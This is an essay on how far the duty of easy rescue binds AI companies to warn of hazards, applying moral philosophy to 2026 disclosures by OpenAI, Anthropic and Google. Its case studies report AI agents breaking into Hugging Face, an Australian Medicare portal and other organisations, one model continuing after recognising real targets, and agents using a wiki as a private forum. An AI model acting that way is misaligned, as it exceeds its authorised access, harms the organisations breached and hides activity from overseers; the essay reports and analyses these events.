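The benefit of a warning falls from $10 billion to $1 billion if it cuts the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points instead of 1. A company that would rather keep quiet can therefore make silence look justified by assuming that few people will act on the warning. Anyone checking the company's calculation should ask what evidence supports that assumption, such as how many customers acted on earlier notices.

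### What the money values leave out

A figure like $10 million per life usually comes from what people will pay to reduce small risks. If someone would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, dividing the payment by the risk gives $10 million. But that person knows about the risk and decides whether avoiding it is worth $1,000. The people the company could warn don't know about the hazard, so they can't make that choice without a warning. Being able to choose matters even to those who would have survived anyway.

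The sums also leave out how the losses are spread. At $10 million a death, a loss of $2.5 billion is as bad as 250 deaths. That is hard to believe when much of the loss consists of a few dollars each from millions of savers. The total still matters, but if only the total counts, two million people losing $5 each is as bad as one person dying.

The averages also don't show whether deaths would happen together. A small chance that 100,000 people die at once may be worse than the same expected number of separate deaths, because a single disaster could overwhelm hospitals or destroy a whole town. The table also leaves out injuries and grief, which are more reasons to warn. But it leaves out a reason against warning too, since a salesperson who has to give up her job may lose work she enjoyed as well as her wages.

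### Whether every limit is arbitrary

In *Affirmative duties and the limits of self-sacrifice*, Alexander (1996) argues that limits on the duty to help are morally arbitrary. When American criminal law requires people to help others, it cancels the duty once helping would involve a certain level of risk or sacrifice, even if the other person faces a greater one.

Alexander compares this with a problem about rules against harming people. Some philosophers hold that you may kill an innocent person to prevent a catastrophe, but not to save a few others. They then have to say how many deaths make a catastrophe, and why 1,000 would be enough if 999 were not. Anyone who limits the duty to help similarly has to explain why a helper must accept one loss but not a slightly larger one. Assigning weights doesn't avoid the problem, because someone can always ask why a weight is ten rather than nine.

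Barry and Øverland doubt that anyone knows exactly how much a helper must bear, and they say it seems artificial to make such ideas very precise. This is a good reason to distrust exact limits, but not to think that there are none. You can be sure that you must ruin your shoes to save a child, and that you need not give up both legs, without knowing where between them the limit falls.

The exact weight often makes no difference. If the warning would prevent 1,000 deaths and the company can cite $0.5 billion in costs, it has to warn at any weight below 20. If the warning would prevent only 100 deaths, the limit is two, so the company could escape its duty by claiming a weight of 2.1 instead of 1.9. It would need a very good argument for such a precise number.

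A weight of one is much less open to the charge, because it counts everyone's losses equally. A company that wants a heavier weight therefore bears most of the burden of justifying a number.

### Sally's complaint

Sobel, in *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection*, asks why the helper's loss should get special attention. In his example, Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent but reduced life with one. Sally will die unless she gets one of them. Most people think Joe is allowed to refuse because he would lose so much.

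But Sally could complain that she loses even more under a morality that lets Joe refuse. We can dismiss her complaint only if we already believe that losses morality requires people to accept matter more than losses it allows them to suffer. Sobel concludes that the size of Joe's loss cannot be the basic reason for excusing him. He also points out that people who go without help are usually worse off than those who could help them, though his argument doesn't depend on this.

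The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a duty makes demands only on the person who has it. If Joe has to give up a kidney, morality demands something of him. If he may refuse, Sally suffers, but she isn't required to do anything. If her loss counted as a demand too, we would be close to saying that Joe must always do whatever produces the most good. The encyclopedia also denies that the complaint relies only on the difference between causing harm and allowing it. A duty not to kill someone to save your own life can be very demanding, even though following it only means allowing your own death.

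Sobel's answer to part of this is that we can use the word "demand" only for what morality tells people to do, but we then have to show why the losses people bear by complying matter more than the losses of people left without help. Otherwise a morality that is less demanding in this sense might simply leave people worse off.

The encyclopedia's reply explains what Joe's complaint is, but it doesn't justify giving his loss extra weight. That justification has to come from something else, such as his authority over his own body, which may well be enough. A comparable justification is much harder to find for a company, and a person who was never warned could fairly ask why the company's money should get ten times its usual weight when compared with her life.

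### When the company made the hazard

A company that created a danger has to accept a larger loss to warn of it than one that only happened to learn of it. In Barry and Øverland's example, Bill sees a child drowning in a river. They think that if he pushed her in, or carelessly knocked her in, he must bear a great deal to get her out, and other people may force him to.

It also takes a larger loss to yourself to justify harming someone than to justify not rescuing them, if any loss can justify harm. You might be justified in letting someone die to avoid losing your legs, but not in killing someone to avoid it.

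A developer that learns its model is dangerous and keeps selling it without a warning adds to the danger with every sale. Its conduct is therefore much closer to harming people than to failing to rescue them, and the developer would find a weight of ten hard to defend.

The maker of a hazard may also be blameless. Suppose that, through bad luck, Anne caused a child to fall into the water and doesn't know the child is there. Many people think she can be made to bear a larger cost than a bystander. But if Bill knows about the child and could save her easily, Barry and Øverland would rather impose the cost on him than on Anne. Similarly, an AI company that knowingly hides a flaw in another developer's model could owe more than the developer that made the flaw but doesn't know about it.

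### When the company profited from it

Someone can profit from a danger without having created it. Suppose a beach café takes $300 more than usual because the council forgot to put up a flag warning of strong currents. The owner has done nothing wrong. But if a swimmer gets into trouble and hiring a boat to reach him costs $300, she has little reason to object to paying, because she would be no worse off than if the flag had been up and fewer people had come.

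This suggests that profit raises the limit by roughly the amount of the profit. Barry and Øverland note that their argument assumes a helper rightfully owns what he has, which they think is questionable for much of today's wealth. The assumption is certainly questionable for money a company made because its customers didn't know about a hazard.

If the example company has already made $0.3 billion from buyers who would have stayed away had they known about the hazard, it should accept a cost $0.3 billion higher than a company that made nothing from such buyers. The company already has this money, so it is separate from the $0.4 billion in future sales that the company can't cite. If the company knew about the hazard when it made those past sales, it should accept a still higher cost because of what it did to its customers, not just because it profited.

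### When the company failed to warn earlier

Barry and Øverland's main argument is that refusing an easy rescue raises the limit on what you must do later. They use made-up units of cost. Suppose Bill must bear up to 10 units to save the child. He could save her for 1 unit by throwing her a float, but he doesn't. The river then carries her into rough water, where saving her would cost him 15 units.

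Bill can't now excuse himself by saying that 15 is over his limit. Because he did nothing, either he or the child has to suffer a bigger loss than anyone needed to before, and it is fair for him to bear at least some of the difference. One way to work out his new limit is to start with the original 10 and add the 9 units by which it exceeded the cost of the float. His new limit is then 19, which is more than 15, so he has to save her.

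Barry and Øverland think this sum is too crude. If the first rescue would have cost Bill exactly 10, refusing it would add nothing to his limit, which seems wrong. The sum is also too lenient when the first rescue would have cost him almost nothing. If he could have saved the child by pressing a button beside him, but preferred to drink his tea in peace, the sum would only double his limit, and they think he would have to bear much more than that.

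Suppose the example company found its hazard six months ago, when a government could still have reached the people at risk. A confidential report would have cost $10 million, and the company kept quiet even though it had a duty to accept a loss of up to $1 billion. The simple sum adds the $990 million difference to the company's limit, raising it to $1.99 billion, which is still less than the $2.5 billion that a public warning costs now. But the report would have cost only 1% of what the company had to accept, so the case is much like Bill's button, and the company would probably have to warn even if it could count the whole $2.5 billion.

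Several things can reduce the increase:

- If Bill didn't know about the child, and nobody could reasonably have expected him to, his limit stays the same.
- If he wasn't sure that the button would work, others may impose much less on him.
- If he tried to save her and failed through his own fault, his effort may count in his favour.

A company that found a puzzling test result and investigated it at once is in a much better position than one that understood the danger and filed the result away.

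The company might also say that it always meant to warn people later. Barry and Øverland see nothing wrong with a delay that puts the child in no extra danger and causes her no distress. But someone who chooses to wait has to accept a higher cost if the rescue becomes more expensive. Delaying a warning is rarely harmless, since people go on using the product in the meantime.

However often Bill refuses to help, he should not ordinarily have to accept a cost greater than what is at stake for the person who needs help. If he keeps refusing to press a button that would stop Jill's suit from getting wet, he may eventually have to let his own suit get wet to protect hers, but he never has to suffer a serious injury for it. Past failures can lower a helper's weight towards one, but ordinarily not below it. If a company's warning would save 100 lives on average, worth $1 billion in total, the company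 would not normally have to lose more than $1 billion to give it, even if it had stayed silent earlier.

The same argument applies to several developers who all know of a hazard and keep quiet. Barry and Øverland imagine five bystanders who each refuse to save a child. Later, others can impose the whole cost on only one of the five. Barry and Øverland think they may do so if the cost is no more than all five together should have borne. That person can then ask the other four for compensation. By this reasoning, a government could order one developer to publish a warning and leave it to recover part of the cost from the rest.

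### Dunfee's formula

Few writers have proposed a limit specifically for companies. Dunfee (2006) offers the most exact figure in *Do Firms with Unique Competencies for Rescuing Victims of Human Catastrophes*, although it is a minimum rather than a maximum. The formula comes from the argument about drug companies and AIDS that Dubbink criticised. De los Reyes (2022) sets out its terms in *The All-Stakeholders-Considered Case for Corporate Beneficence*.

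The duty applies to a company with a unique ability to rescue the victims of a human catastrophe, which means that no other company is better able to do it. A catastrophe must already be causing severe injury, deprivation or death to hundreds of thousands of people. The company has to spend at least the largest of four sums:

1. what it spent on social projects in its most recent year
2. its average yearly spending on them over five years (Dunfee's abstract says "trend")
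3. the average for its industry
4. the average for companies in its home country

A company may spend less if it is in serious financial trouble. Dunfee's example is Merck, which faced heavy liabilities over Vioxx. A company may also keep some of the money for its existing projects if the case for them is equally strong.

Suppose the example company spent $40 million on social projects last year and has averaged $30 million, while the industry average is $50 million and the national average is $10 million. Dunfee's formula would require it to spend at least $50 million, which is 2% of what the warning would cost. The formula sets only a minimum, so it doesn't follow that the company may refuse to pay the other 98%.

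The formula also fits warnings badly. Before a hazard has hurt anybody, there is no catastrophe in Dunfee's sense, and even 100,000 deaths might be too few to qualify. Dubbink objects that the formula works like a voluntary tax, and de los Reyes finds this persuasive. Someone with a duty of rescue should ask what to do here and now, but a company could pay its yearly sum without rescuing anybody. An AI developer could likewise spend $50 million on safety research without warning anyone about a flaw it had found.

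De los Reyes thinks the idea behind the formula is what a company can afford once managers have considered everyone with a stake in it. He uses this idea to guide managers who already want to help others, but a board that doesn't want to help could easily decide it can't afford to. What a company can afford also doesn't depend on how many people are in danger, so the same limit would apply to a hazard that could kill ten people and one that could kill a million.

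### Friedland's "undue risk"

Friedland sets the limit by risk instead of spending, since he requires a company to help only if it can do so "without putting itself at undue risk". He says the duty arises when an overwhelming scientific consensus confirms a public crisis, the company is uniquely placed to intervene, and it can do so at marginal cost.

One of Friedland's examples suggests what he means by marginal. Walmart persuaded customers to buy fluorescent light bulbs, which cost $4.22 each in 2011, instead of ordinary ones at $1.20. A fluorescent bulb lasted about ten times as long, so Walmart sold $4.22 worth of bulbs instead of $12 worth, a fall of about 65%. Friedland calls this loss minimal, presumably because light bulbs are a small part of Walmart's business. By that standard, a fall of 0.5% in the example company's value would probably be marginal too.

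At the other extreme, he says a pharmaceutical company need not give away so many drugs during an epidemic that it risks bankruptcy, because its managers might be unable to justify this to shareholders. A better reason in that case is that a bankrupt company can't make more drugs. That reason doesn't apply to most warnings, which people can still use after the company has closed.

Friedland's first condition would be a problem if an AI company applied it to a warning. He was thinking of obesity and climate change, which had already been the subject of plenty of public research, but there can be no scientific consensus about a hazard that only one company has seen. A company could create its own excuse by keeping its test results secret, so it should be enough that the company has good evidence of the danger. "Undue risk" also needs more detail, because how much risk is undue depends on what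 harm the warning would prevent. A 5% chance of bankruptcy might be too much to prevent a few minor injuries, but not to prevent 1,000 deaths.

### When the warnings keep coming

A company that could easily bear the cost of one warning might struggle to bear the cost of fifty. Suppose there is a long row of ponds with a child drowning in each. Saving one child would take little of your time, but saving them all would leave you no time for anything else. Applying the same weight to the whole row doesn't change the result, because if the good done by each rescue is more than ten times your sacrifice, the total good is also more than ten times your total sacrifice.

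Cullity contrasts two ways of judging a series of rescues. On the iterative approach, you ask only whether the next rescue would be too great a sacrifice. On the aggregative approach, you also count what you have already given up. He defends the aggregative approach by arguing that we would otherwise be morally required to help people do wrong. Arneson rejects this argument.

A simpler defence is that a series of sacrifices can be too much to require even when each one is small. A parent who works late one evening loses very little, but if she works late every evening, she misses most of her children's childhood. She can reasonably object to the whole series, even though no single evening makes the difference. A critic will say that an evening at home is a poor excuse for letting the next child drown. A defender can reply that you don't have to show what is special about the next child, only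 that the whole series would be too much, although you must still do a reasonable part of it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to take past sacrifices into account. One is a ceiling on everything you give up in your life, but once you had reached it, you could refuse to spend even $1 to save a drowning child. The other, which Pummer suggests, gives your losses more weight as they add up, so each new rescue has to do more good than the last to be required. Even then, you should never be allowed to leave a child in the water just to keep your clothes clean. Your losses may also count for less if you have seldom helped anyone, so you might have a duty that a more generous person would not.

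If a company may not give its own losses extra weight, adding up the losses from several warnings does not strengthen its excuse for staying silent. Ten warnings at $2.5 billion each would cost $25 billion, but if each prevented 1,000 deaths on average, their benefit would be worth $100 billion, still four times the cost. The saver with $1,000 in the company would lose about $50 in all, which would give her a slightly stronger complaint, but hardly one that outweighs 10,000 lives.

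Later warnings might also do less good, because customers who get a notice every week may stop reading them. The company can reduce this problem by listing minor hazards in one monthly notice and sending urgent warnings separately.

The row of ponds is also a misleading analogy for a company whose hazards are in its own models. Unlike a passer-by, who has no control over how many children fall in, the company decides how many models to release and how carefully to test them first. It is more like someone who keeps digging ponds beside a school and then objects to the number of rescues he has to make. If giving so many warnings is too great a burden, the company can release fewer models.

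A developer that keeps finding flaws in other companies' products is closer to the passer-by. It didn't create the dangers, and it may have spent a lot of money looking for them. It has good reason to ask those companies to pay for some of the work, or to limit how much it does. But it should still tell them about the flaws it has already found, since a telephone call costs almost nothing.

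## AI company disclosures of 2026 judged step by step

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a long task with little supervision.) OpenAI investigated the attack with outside advisers and published a technical report. OpenAI and Anthropic also searched their records for similar events, and developers had to decide whom to tell about the ones discovered. In August, OpenAI made a related decision about Astra, a model it had not yet released.

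| Hazard | When it arose | When the company knew | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's possible skill at cyberattacks | During development | By 7 August | 7 August, from OpenAI |
| OpenAI's breach of an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June, US time | By 12 August | By 23 September, from the prime minister |
| Anthropic's breaches of three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July, from Anthropic |
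| Google's breaches of three companies | May | End of July | 18 September, from a newspaper |

### OpenAI's statement about Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model at that level could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks, with little or no human guidance. The tests were preliminary, and OpenAI had not yet classified the model.

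OpenAI warned everyone at once in a blog post. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags Possibly 'Critical' Cybersecurity Capabilities Of Its Upcoming AI Model Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought the public and security specialists should know about a possible shift in what models can do. OpenAI paused work on Astra that fell short of stricter security rules, and said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before release. Because it gave the warning, OpenAI did not need to argue that warning would cost too much.

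A public statement was the right kind of warning because the risk extended to anyone whose computers a more capable attacker could reach. It gave them nearly four weeks' notice. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, and AFP reported that it began releasing the model to selected customers two days later. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that only a small group of testers would get the strongest cyber tools. However, the public statement didn't identify any flaws to fix, so a hospital that read it could do little except speed up repairs it already knew it needed. OpenAI's restrictions on the model probably protected people more than the statement did.

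The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the blog post as announcing a delay to Astra's release. A delay can be very expensive for a developer, but it counts as a cost of the warning only if the warning caused it. OpenAI's framework already required safeguards before the company could release a model this capable, so OpenAI would presumably have delayed Astra even if it had told nobody. In that case, any sales lost to the delay were not a cost of the warning.

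The statement may even have helped OpenAI. A company that says its model might be dangerously good at finding flaws in software also tells programmers that the model is very good with software. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer thezvi later listed Astra's quality among the reasons Anthropic had a weaker summer than OpenAI.

Even if OpenAI meant the statement as an advertisement, people still got the warning. The possible gain matters because a company's willingness to give a profitable warning is weak evidence that it would give an expensive one.

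On this evidence, OpenAI did what it had to do about Astra, at little or no net cost. The date of the first worrying test results could change that conclusion. OpenAI paused work with Astra that fell short of its new rules, so that work was already under way. The company acted promptly if the results were only a few days old on 7 August. But if staff had known since June and carried on as before, OpenAI was exposing other people to a risk without telling them, and none of the costs discussed here would have excused that.

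### The Australian Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance system, and an agency called Services Australia runs it. In June, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be researching medical spending got into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved data that was not public. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or other personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November:

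| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, inform Australia's signals intelligence agency and take the portal offline |
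| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |

Zimmermann (2026) reported on 23 September, in *OpenAI breached Australian government site in June, PM Albanese reveals*, that the Australian public learned of the breach when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it.

The decision to warn should have been easy, because OpenAI knew exactly which organisation its agent had entered and notifying it privately would have taken a few hours of staff time. OpenAI waited 29 days after recording the incident, then wrote to an address where nobody was expecting an urgent message. Telephoning the intelligence agency that Services Australia itself contacted five days later would have taken little more effort and been much more likely to work.

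Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the delay to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he says the company wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. Staff had also thought of the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical people to tell, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Kwon apologised and said the response was "not good enough". Neither explanation involved lost revenue, shareholders, competitors or lawsuits.

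Waiting for more facts is sometimes reasonable, because a false alarm wastes the recipient's time. Services Australia spent several days checking the flaw. OpenAI was searching through billions of old runs, and by October it had told more than 100 organisations about incidents. If it had reported every odd entry in its logs, many recipients might have investigated for nothing.

But Services Australia could decide how much effort a vague report deserved, and it had records of its own systems that OpenAI lacked. OpenAI could have sent two sentences in August and the details in September. Kwon now agrees it is better to inform people even with partial information. When another OpenAI agent breached a New South Wales government system shortly before the hearing, the company told the state within 48 hours. It could do so partly because it had begun monitoring its training runs as they happened,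 which it could also have done earlier.

Albanese later called the breach minor. If he was right, the duty of easy rescue may not apply, because it concerns serious harm. But OpenAI's own agent had entered the portal, so the company was less like a passer-by who sees someone drowning than like a driver who has scraped a parked car and has to leave a note even if the scratch is small.

The portal's flaw also stayed open while OpenAI waited, and someone else might have found it. In HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, says attackers once took about two and a half years to exploit a flaw after its detection and now take about ten hours. OpenAI's 29 days were about 70 times as long. The comparison is rough because there is no sign that any attacker knew of this flaw, but a company that builds such capable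 agents had good reason to worry that one might find it.

The government was responsible for some of the later delay. Services Australia rated the impact as low, and the prime minister's office first heard nine days after OpenAI's email. On 18 September, the agency's security chief told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. From then on, OpenAI wasn't solely responsible for the public not being told.

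The disclosure brought OpenAI bad publicity and a public hearing, but little else. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Albanese was deeply disappointed by the delay. An earlier warning would also have made headlines, but Kwon would have had much less to apologise for, so the anger was more a result of warning late than of warning at all. OpenAI was spending over $500,000 a day reviewing old runs, or more than $180 million a year if that continued, but this money was for finding incidents. Telling an agency about an incident the company has already found costs almost nothing extra.

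OpenAI also deserves some credit for eventually speaking up. Kwon accepted that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the email. On a small scale, OpenAI was in the same position as the example company whose hazard would stay hidden if it said nothing.

OpenAI should have warned Services Australia in August, and nothing it would have lost by doing so could excuse waiting a month. How bad this was depends on who at the company had understood the August record, and when. If no one had read it among the thousands of others, the fault lay mainly in how OpenAI organised its review. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the company formally told the government. If senior executives already knew of the breach by then, they passed up an even easier chance to mention it, and their silence would be much harder to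 forgive.

### Anthropic and Google

Irregular is an Israeli company that tests the security of AI models. In tests it ran for several developers, models that were supposed to deal only with invented companies reached real ones. Irregular says it notified the developers in late July.

On 30 July, Anthropic announced that its models had breached three organisations. Google's Gemini had also breached three companies, in May, but Google made no announcement. Google confirmed the breaches on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Google said it had notified authorities and made sure the three companies knew.

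The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google said it didn't make the hacks public because Gemini had done the companies no damage. Google also said that Gemini's safety checks had worked as intended, because it stopped each time once it recognised that the company was real. Google was denying that a public warning would have rescued anybody, which is not an argument about cost.

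The argument is somewhat persuasive. The three companies needed to know most urgently, and they would have learned nothing new from a press release if Google had already informed them. Irregular said in September that it had fixed the known problems weeks earlier. Anyone running similar tests could also have learned of the danger from OpenAI and Anthropic by the beginning of August.

Even so, other people could have used the information. A government deciding how strictly to regulate these tests would want to know whether the problem affected two developers or four. Customers might want to know what Gemini does when it gets somewhere it shouldn't be. Google was also judging its own conduct when it decided there had been no damage, and nobody outside the company could check that judgment while the incident was secret.

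Google would probably have lost little by publishing. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) points out that Anthropic's model, Claude, did not stop when it realised it was dealing with real companies. Google could have announced in August that its model had behaved better than a competitor's. When a company would lose so little by giving a warning, the warning is worth giving even if it does only a little good.

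No accepted rule required Google to publish. CTech reports that OpenAI, when asked about an earlier incident, acknowledged that developers have no established standard for what to disclose about unintended behaviour. OpenAI's agents had used a German-language wiki as a private forum, and the company said nothing until outsiders reported it, according to Insurance Business' *Whoops, we did it again*. So Google was not unusual, though that doesn't excuse it.

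Anthropic had a stronger reason to publish than Google did, because a model that continues after recognising a real target is more dangerous than one that stops. It also seemed to have more to lose. On 1 June, it announced that it was confidentially submitting a draft registration statement, which a US company needs before it can offer shares to the public (Anthropic, 2026). Less than two months later, it told potential investors that its models had broken into other people's systems.

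But the planned offering also made silence riskier, because people who buy shares without knowing about a serious problem may sue when it comes out, as Merck's shareholders did over Vioxx. OpenAI had already admitted to a similar incident, which probably made Anthropic's news less shocking. So the net cost of disclosing was likely smaller than the timing suggests.

Anthropic raised its published estimate of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company cited the recent disclosures as the reason, although it thought its arguments probably still supported its earlier rating of "very low". A worse rating may put off some customers, but losing sales that depend on buyers' ignorance does not excuse a company from disclosing a risk.

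Anthropic was right to publish, and nothing it stood to lose would have excused it from doing so. Google met its more important duty by informing the three companies, but it should probably also have published a short account in August. This was a smaller failure than OpenAI's delay in Australia, where the organisation at risk knew nothing for a month.

Both verdicts could change. In its statement, Google did not say when the three companies heard about the breaches. If they heard in late July, Google's silence left only the wider public uninformed. If they heard in September, when journalists were already asking questions, Google acted much as OpenAI did. Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September, after one of its researchers had resigned over safety. If the company already knew of that incident on 30 July, its disclosure was less candid than it looked.

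### Paused work and official inquiries

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. In late September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Both decisions must have been expensive. But a company that finds such problems has reason to stop and fix them even if nobody else knows, so most of the expense came from the hazards themselves.

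Publicity could have made the pauses longer. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, responded to the disclosures by demanding that the companies stop developing their technology. If OpenAI's engineers needed one week to fix a problem and the company waited a second week only to calm its critics, the second week was a cost of disclosure that the company could cite. An impartial official might still think the extra week of checking had some value for the public.

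Disclosure attracted attention from politicians. On 6 August, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic demanding more information about their security practices. Google's breaches were still secret, so its silence may have spared it a similar letter. A careful company can reasonably resent that unfairness. But answering a senator only takes some lawyers' time, and the company has no right to complain if her questions expose real weaknesses.

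Other inquiries may have had little to do with the companies' decisions to speak. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley was investigating OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. But Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI found that its agents were responsible, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack secret. On 30 September, an official of the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency for consumer protection and competition, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. According to Axios, that inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, in which case the disclosure can't have caused it.

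The Australian inquiry has gone furthest. On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review of the Medicare breach. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a website that follows such incidents. The government published the recommendations but not the findings behind them. It also plans a new AI regulator and is considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious harm by AI systems. A bill is expected to reach parliament in early 2027, according to cash.ch's *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker in die Pflicht*.

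OpenAI will probably not be punished. HeadTopics reports that its agent broke no current law, and that the police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Future offenders may be punished, but companies that report promptly are expected to get some protection from penalties, so they would risk less by warning early than by warning late. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that until such a law exists, companies decide for themselves whether to disclose an incident of this kind.

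### Why rising revenue doesn't show that disclosure was free

OpenAI's revenue grew quickly after its disclosures. The Business Times put its annual revenue rate above $40 billion in August, and Axios put it near $70 billion at the end of September. Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. For Anthropic, the sources are Reuters, a Bloomberg figure that thezvi repeats, and the registration statement the company filed publicly in October.

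| Company | Figure | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Annual revenue rate above $40 billion in August | A press report |
| OpenAI | Annual revenue rate near $70 billion in late September | **Unnamed sources** |
| OpenAI | Valuation of $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March | A press report of what OpenAI was seeking, not a completed deal |
| Anthropic | Annual revenue rate above $65 billion at the end of July | **One unnamed source** |
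| Anthropic | Revenue of $16.3 billion from January to June | Registration statement |
| Anthropic | Revenue of $16.8 billion from July to September | A press report |
| Anthropic | Valuation above $1 trillion | An expectation before the share sale |

The figures don't show whether the disclosures put off customers and investors, because we don't know what would have happened without them. Suppose OpenAI's annual revenue rate rose from $40 billion to $70 billion, but would have reached $72 billion if it had disclosed nothing. Disclosure then cost it $2 billion a year, even though its revenue rose by $30 billion.

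Growth alone can't measure the effect of disclosure, because many other things changed during those weeks. OpenAI released Astra in September, and a new flagship model can easily bring in more customers than an embarrassing announcement drives away. OpenAI also had the most publicised incidents of any developer and still grew by roughly three quarters, which doesn't show that breaking into other people's computers helped its sales.

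Anthropic's figures could be misread in the opposite direction, as proof that disclosure is ruinous. Thezvi puts its growth between the second and third quarters at 45%, which implies revenue of about $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $4.7 billion in the first, a rise of almost 150%. Growth therefore fell sharply in the quarter when Anthropic admitted to its breaches. Thezvi offers more ordinary explanations, such as disappointing models, stronger competition and a possible seasonal dip. Any of these could hide a modest effect of the disclosure, good or bad.

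Researchers would usually use an event study to isolate the disclosure's effect, but neither company's shares were publicly traded at the time. Thezvi mentions that prediction markets implied a fall of about 4% in Anthropic's value when its third-quarter revenue came out. If those markets were also active on 30 July, a researcher could look for a similar fall then. The result would be imprecise, especially since other developers' incidents were in the news that week, but it would still be better evidence than a revenue figure two months later.

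### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, is the public version of the document it had submitted in June. Risks that could hurt investors take up 93 of its 335 pages. SpaceX's equivalent list took up 38 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

Several of these risks resemble the events of the summer. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company warns of its models gaining access to other people's systems and of lawsuits over harm they cause. In these passages, the company presents the incidents themselves as the threat to its business. It does not claim that the expense would come from telling people about them, as a company might if it wanted to excuse its silence.

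Anthropic also warns that a serious safety incident at any leading developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring new regulation that hurts Anthropic's business. If Anthropic found a dangerous flaw that a rival's model shared, the net cost of warning the rival would therefore be lower, because the warning could prevent an accident that would cost Anthropic money too.

The company could afford an expensive warning, unlike the start-up that would run out of money within a month. It had about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so a loss of $2.5 billion would be about 1.9% of that. But it has also promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, by thezvi's count, so it can't treat all of the cash as spare.

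Anthropic tells investors in its filing that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but a risk list like this doesn't count as a warning here, because it is too general to help anyone protect themselves. Companies also write such lists partly to defend themselves against shareholder lawsuits, and commonly include almost everything that could go wrong. Thezvi thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, so that Anthropic looks more like an ordinary business. A company that has told investors it might one day cause a disaster still has to warn the people in danger when it finds a specific way that could happen.
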